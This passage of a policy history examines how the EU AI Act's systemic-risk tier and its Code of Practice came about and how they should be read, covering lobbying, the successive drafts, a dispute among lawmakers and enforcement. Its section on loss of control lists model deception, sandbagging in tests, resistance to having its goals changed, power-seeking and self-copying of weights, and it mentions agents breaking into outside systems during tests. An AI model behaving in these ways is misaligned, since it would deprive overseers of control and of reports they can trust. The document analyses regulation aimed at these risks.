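The order came too late to be the source of the idea of a tier, but an earlier American text could have been. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, several of which applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Von der Leyen mentioned these commitments in her September speech. Spain's officials had this example of special treatment for the strongest models three months before they wrote their paper, and they also had a European example of a tier in the Digital Services Act.

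The warnings may have had an indirect effect here too, since some of the executives who signed the extinction statement in May ran companies that signed the commitments in July. But the White House had been meeting with those companies since early May, before the statement was published.

### Lobbying by safety groups

The Future of Life Institute has the longest record, and Article 28b's duties on performance, safety and cybersecurity reasonably match what Max Tegmark had asked of the committees in March 2022. But other speakers at that hearing had asked for something similar, so the record cannot show whose requests mattered. Each group that asked also has an interest in claiming credit.

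The advice of RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, resembles the tier more closely because it included a test based on computing power. But the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues had set out much the same approach, and it circulated far more widely among officials. RCG may have reinforced an idea already under discussion.

A looser version of the claim is more plausible. On this version, safety researchers supplied the law's criterion without having to convince anyone of the danger. By the autumn of 2023, people who worried about catastrophe had produced most of the available writing on how to recognise a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Negotiators who wanted a tier, for whatever reason, needed a criterion, and training compute was the one available. This would explain why a law that never mentions extinction uses a measure that people worried about extinction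 had been recommending, and it is consistent with the lack of discussion of extinction in the chamber.

### Lobbying by companies

If the critics are right that the large AI companies talked about extinction to distract from their current products, a narrow tier for the strongest models would have suited those companies.

Some of the evidence fits the critics' claim that AI companies ask for rules on future models while resisting rules on current ones. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately argued to EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the United States Senate that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. About a week later, in London, he said that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days.

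The final text does not fit so well with the idea that companies used extinction warnings to obtain a narrow tier. The negotiators lowered the compute threshold, which probably brought OpenAI's GPT-4 into the tier, and they made the duties binding. The companies also did not base their arguments on catastrophic risk in their papers from the autumn. If they had been using the warnings to obtain a narrow tier, their lobbyists should have been pressing for one.

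Company lobbying explains the lower tier better than the warnings do. European developers had complained for months about the burden on small firms, and their governments could block a deal, which would explain why the negotiators dropped the duty to evaluate every model. People worried about extinction had little reason to defend the duties on smaller models, which were not the ones they feared. The warnings may have helped the companies indirectly, by giving negotiators a respectable reason to concentrate on the top tier. This is a guess, and the need for votes in the Council would have been reason enough.

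### Documents that would settle more of it

Much of the uncertainty comes from the secrecy of the trilogues, and releasing the negotiating tables could resolve some of it. These tables have four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the emerging compromise. In 2018, in a case Emilio De Capitani brought against Parliament, the EU's General Court ruled that there is no general presumption against releasing the fourth column. Tables from October to December 2023 would date each change in the tier more exactly than leaks do. For example, finding the phrase about control in a table from mid-October would rule out the Bletchley explanation.

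The Commission's compromise of 19 November matters most, since it brought "systemic risks" into the negotiations on models. An explanatory note or internal email from that week might show what its drafters were considering. A reference to the extinction statement would be strong evidence that the warnings influenced the compromise, while a reference to the Digital Services Act or the American order would suggest a more ordinary origin. Perhaps the most likely finding is a document that cites all of them, which would be the least conclusive.

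Since 2019, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. The lists show who met them and when, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Researchers could compare the papers that lobbyists handed over with successive drafts of the law, looking for odd phrases or identical mistakes that appear in a lobbyist's paper first. Common terms such as "red-teaming" would not be evidence of copying.

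Interviews would help establish negotiators' motives if the questions were about particular clauses. A negotiator asked only whether the warnings influenced the Act could give whatever answer suited his reputation. If he were asked who first proposed the 10^25 threshold before the 6 December meeting, and what the argument for it was, colleagues from other institutions could confirm or deny his answer.

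## Whether the systemic-risk rules are about catastrophe or about all large harms

A company whose model falls into the systemic-risk tier needs to know which dangers to look for, but people read the Act's definition of systemic risk in two ways. On the narrow reading, the rules concern disasters that only the strongest models could cause, such as an attack with an engineered virus or a system that nobody can switch off. On the broad reading, they also cover large-scale discrimination, damage to elections and other violations of fundamental rights, the harms that rights groups wanted to put first in 2023.

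The two readings came into conflict when experts wrote the Code of Practice, which sets out how model makers can meet their duties. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Each time, they changed the list of risks that companies had to assess.

### The drafters and the stakes

Article 56 of the Act provides for such a code, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and around 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Nitarshan Rajkumar was one of his vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group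 on governance. Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had suggested a compute threshold, was a vice-chair of that group.

Companies have to spend money on each risk on the list. The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the company first writes scenarios in which this happens. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as what an amateur could find out anyway, and tests how much the model adds. It then traces the steps from a request to an attack, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. If the risk is above those limits, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the steps.

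The company must finish this procedure before it puts the model on the market, and keep monitoring afterwards. It chooses its own limits, which is a weakness whatever the risk. But a risk that the company never identifies as systemic does not go through the procedure at all.

### Four versions of the list

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
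| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, and includes disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Must consider |
| Privacy violations | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
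| Sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |

The November draft had six compulsory risks. The sixth, which the table leaves out, was the use of models to automate AI research, listed because it could speed up development unpredictably. In later versions the drafters treated it as part of loss of control. The entry on manipulation was very broad, covering election interference, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". The drafters were unsure of the list, since they asked readers what makes a risk systemic.

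In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, feared that heavy spending on some of the listed categories would leave risks "more grounded in recent evidence" without resources. They also doubted that a company could handle such risks by examining the model alone, out of context. These complaints are in tension, because if discrimination depends on context, a code for model makers is a poor place to deal with it, however good the evidence that it happens.

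*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024) gives the drafters' criteria for systemic risk. Besides the conditions in the Act's definition, they looked for harm that comes fast, sets off further harm, cannot be undone, or can be caused by just a few people. They also asked whether international bodies already recognised the risk and whether a model maker could assess it.

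These criteria describe a catastrophe rather well. An escaped virus, for example, meets all four conditions about the nature of the harm. Biased hiring software harms people slowly, one rejected application at a time, and a court can sometimes remedy the harm. The drafters nevertheless kept discrimination on the compulsory list, giving the example of models that pass illegal bias on to many other products. They excluded deliberate misuse, so a company would have had to look for bias in its model but not for employers using it to discriminate deliberately.

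In the same draft, the AI Office warned that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines contained no exhaustive list, and companies had to look for one in the Code.

*Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) compared the drafts of the Code of Practice and found that in the March version, risks to democratic processes and to rights such as non-discrimination were now only "for potential consideration". The official summary described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Under its commitment on identifying risks, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) would have companies select the risks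 "significant enough" to need further work.

The incident rules in the March draft's safety section did not match this change. They gave a company fifteen days to report an incident in which its model had led to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. A company could therefore choose not to look for discrimination before release and still have to report it afterwards. The drafters treated rights violations as serious enough to investigate once they had occurred, so it is hard to defend letting companies choose whether to look for them beforehand.

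### What members told the committee

Members of Parliament had followed the drafting through a working group on the Act, which Brando Benifei co-chaired. According to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, he reported to the internal market committee on the November draft on 12 December 2024. He wanted companies to share information that would let others assess a model's "algorithmic biases" and check compliance with data protection law. The working group also found the method for identifying systemic risk unclear and asked for an independent expert to assess the risks and the company's safeguards.

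Parliament's negotiators had asked for outside experts before, making them compulsory in their April 2023 draft and optional by June. The December draft, which appeared a week after Benifei spoke, included a separate commitment on external risk assessment. That was too soon for his report to have prompted it, though the working group may have raised the point with the drafters earlier.

Benifei returned to the committee on 17 February 2025 with "serious concerns" about the December draft, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. These covered the transparency of training data and whether firms building on the models could access it. He does not ask for more on weapons or loss of control in either report. Those risks were already on the list, so he did not need to, but his priorities were the ones he had set out in the June 2023 plenary.

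### The letter to Commissioner Virkkunen

The March draft drew a much sharper reaction. On 25 March eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. They were Benifei, six current or former shadow rapporteurs, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council under the Spanish Presidency. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other rapporteur, did not sign.

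All seven of the Parliament's signatories had also signed the April 2023 reply to the pause letter, in which they promised rules to steer "very powerful" AI. Two years later they complained that the rules for such AI had become too narrow. They objected that companies could now decide for themselves whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They did not object to the four remaining risks.

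The signatories noted that the definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole, and that the Act lets the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk tier because of its reach as well as its capabilities. They argued that once a model is in the tier, its provider must assess every risk of the kinds in the definition, with no further test of severity, much as very large platforms must under the Digital Services Act. In their view, the drafters had confused the criteria for classifying a model with the risks the model presents.

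They feared that a provider might "adopt more extreme political positions" and then help to manipulate an election, spread illegal content or restrict the freedom of information. Their remedy does not suit this example, because the company would carry out the risk assessment itself and would already know about a slant it had introduced on purpose. Only a regulator or an outside expert could do much about it, so the example better supports the independent assessment that Benifei had asked for in December.

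The step about severity is legally the weakest. The signatories quoted the kinds of harm from the definition but left out its opening condition, that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The platform law has no such condition. They also cited a 2012 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on patrols at sea because only the legislature may settle essential questions. The Council's decision was binding, but the Code is not, so the March draft would have left the duties in the Act intact. The practical danger was that a company that followed the Code could expect the AI Office to leave it alone, however a court might eventually interpret the definition.

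Kim van Sparrentak, one of the signatories, wrote on social media that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary" (quoted in Dutch News, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025). The article attributes the change to the Commission, but the independent chairs wrote the draft, with legal advice from the AI Office. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'* (2025) highlights a more general objection, that any hierarchy of systemic risks contradicts the Act.

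Civil society groups also wrote to Virkkunen. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they protested against the "downgrading" of fundamental rights, and of sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent, to voluntary measures in an appendix. The word is accurate for discrimination, but the two kinds of images had never been on a compulsory list. Companies had to consider them in December but could ignore them in March.

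### Why the drafters narrowed the list

"I think there is pressure coming from the United States," Benifei told Meyer, and said that no concession would ever satisfy the Trump administration. In February, US Vice President JD Vance had warned European governments in Paris against tightening the rules on American technology companies, which were lobbying hard against parts of the Act.

The timing fits, but the drafters' own criteria also explain much of the change. In December, two months before Vance's speech, they had written that a risk should be one a model maker can meaningfully assess. Discrimination is hard for a model maker to assess because so much of it depends on the customer, so the drafters could have reached the March list by applying their criteria strictly. But that does not explain why they also demoted risks to democratic processes, which they had thought model makers could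 assess when the risk took the form of manipulation. Pressure and the drafters' criteria may both have played a part, and the drafts don't show how much each mattered.

The same thirteen people wrote all three drafts of the Code of Practice, and the first two drafts required providers to assess discrimination as a systemic risk. Bengio's presence among the authors therefore explains less of the Code's focus on catastrophe than a critic of the extinction warnings might suppose.

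Schaake, one of the drafters, told Meyer that the letter made strong points about the law's scope and that the team looked forward to discussing them. Benifei met the AI Office's experts the day he sent the letter and came away thinking they would reverse the changes. The Commission reserved its position until it had seen a final draft.

Safety researchers adapted to each version of the list. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a sample of the risk policy that a company would need. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* drew mainly on the March draft, and its imaginary company was "aiming to address potential catastrophic risks" under the four compulsory headings. The August 2025 edition, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), described systemic risks as large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society,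 and the company promised to look for further risks beyond the four. METR had warned that the earlier sample was not its idea of a perfect policy. The two editions are still a fair indication of how a specialist reader understood the two texts, and the earlier one looked like a policy about catastrophe.

### The final list of July 2025

The four risks that every signatory must assess are now these:

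- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier for someone to attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
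- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Parliament had once asked for "corrigibility" without defining it, and the word disappeared in the trilogues. The Code's entry on loss of control comes close to what researchers mean by the term. The drafters listed possible causes of loss of control, including self-replication, deception, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and "power-seeking behaviour". Elsewhere in the chapter, they defined deception to include a model noticing that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. Their definition of an insider threat covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and the model itself, if it copies its own weights out of the company's storage. The Code addresses the pause letter's worry about control more literally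 than any other text in this history.

Harmful manipulation is the exception among the four risks because it need not kill anyone. It is also what remains of the November draft's coverage of disinformation. A campaign of private conversations with millions of voters, each tailored to persuade that voter, would count. A model that gives wrong polling dates through poor training probably would not, because the drafters required a "strategic distortion" of belief.

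The drafters restored a duty to consider all other risks. A signatory must list those that might be systemic under five categories taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a long set of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, the concentration of power and the two kinds of abusive images. It then assesses whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A risk that meets all three conditions goes through the same full procedure as the risk of biological weapons.

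So a provider can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can consider it and conclude that its model's bias is not specific to strong models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, accurately says that providers must always assess four risks and are expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. The provider first judges those other risks itself and must report its process to the AI Office, which may disagree.

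Parliament's working group accepted this. Benifei and his co-chair, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, welcomed the Code and asked every provider to sign and apply all of it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had influenced the drafting, but thought the drafters had balanced the demands of industry and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the rules on transparency and copyright.

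### The case for each reading

The narrow reading, that the rules are about catastrophe, rests on the word "specific", which excludes harms that models that are cheap to train can also cause. The structure of the Act supports this reading too. A separate chapter on high-risk uses already sets duties for hiring, credit and policing, so there is little reason to cover them again through a special regime for a few dozen models. The compute threshold also fits the narrow reading, because it is a crude way to find discrimination.

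Defenders of the broad reading can point to the list of harms, where lawmakers named fundamental rights separately from health, safety and public security and joined them with "or". If lawmakers had meant only mass casualties, the words "fundamental rights" would add almost nothing, and courts try not to read a law in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. Recital 110 names discrimination, which removes most of the doubt about whether it is covered. The high-risk chapter does not make the systemic-risk tier superfluous, because it puts the duties on firms that cannot see inside the model.

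If its supporters take "specific" strictly, the narrow reading also excludes nearly every risk on the Code's list, except perhaps loss of control. Even biological weapons would not count, because people tried to make them long before there were language models. The word has to mean something milder, that the abilities of the strongest models make the danger considerably worse. Some kinds of discrimination meet that definition. Suppose a new model can work out a person's religion or illness from a few ordinary emails, which older models could not do, and thousands of employers use it to screen applicants. The harm comes from a high-impact capability, even though nobody dies.

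The Act's text supports the broad reading better on which kinds of harm count, but it does not support the claim that every large harm counts, which is roughly what the letter's signatories argued. Bias that is just as strong in a weak model, for example, belongs in the chapter on high-risk uses. The March draft was narrower than the Act because it let companies ignore risks to rights altogether, and the letter was broader. The July text is closest to the Act's definition, since its drafters took both the list of harms and the conditions from it.

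A judge might draw the line elsewhere. Judges work from the published text and its purpose, so they would probably give little weight to the signatories' account, fifteen months later, of what they had intended.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The argument had few consequences for companies before the duties could be enforced. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for new models and will begin in 2027 for existing ones, under the timetable in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Digital Omnibus did not change the compute threshold.

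The Commission can now demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The choice between the readings matters most when the Commission wants a company to reduce a particular risk. It can ask for this only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Companies that signed the Code have already agreed that the four specified risks are systemic. For discrimination, the Commission would first have to show that the harm meets the definition, and the company could contest this in court. Officials with a small staff and a choice of cases therefore have a reason to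 begin with weapons, hacking or loss of control, even if they accept the broad reading.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, combine two of the four risks. An agent that breaks into outside systems during a company's own tests shows both an offensive cyber capability and a failure of control before any customer has used the model. The Code requires companies to take account of near misses, which the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out, and a near miss can oblige them to review their whole risk policy. The Code's March draft gave companies five days to report a model that had copied its own weights out of storage.

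The rules are harder to apply to models that a company keeps to itself. Under the same draft, a company did not have to notify the AI Office of a model it would never sell in the EU. It only had to consider doing so if it made significant internal use of the model. The trajectory towards loss of control that Stuart Russell described to members in Brussels in 2026 could well arise first in such a model.

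Parliament has no part in these decisions. Members can question the Commission in committee, as they did over the drafts, but they cannot make it open a case. The Commission sends its requests for information to the company, and the Act protects trade secrets in the answers, so members may not learn how the Commission interprets the definition until it orders a measure or imposes a fine.
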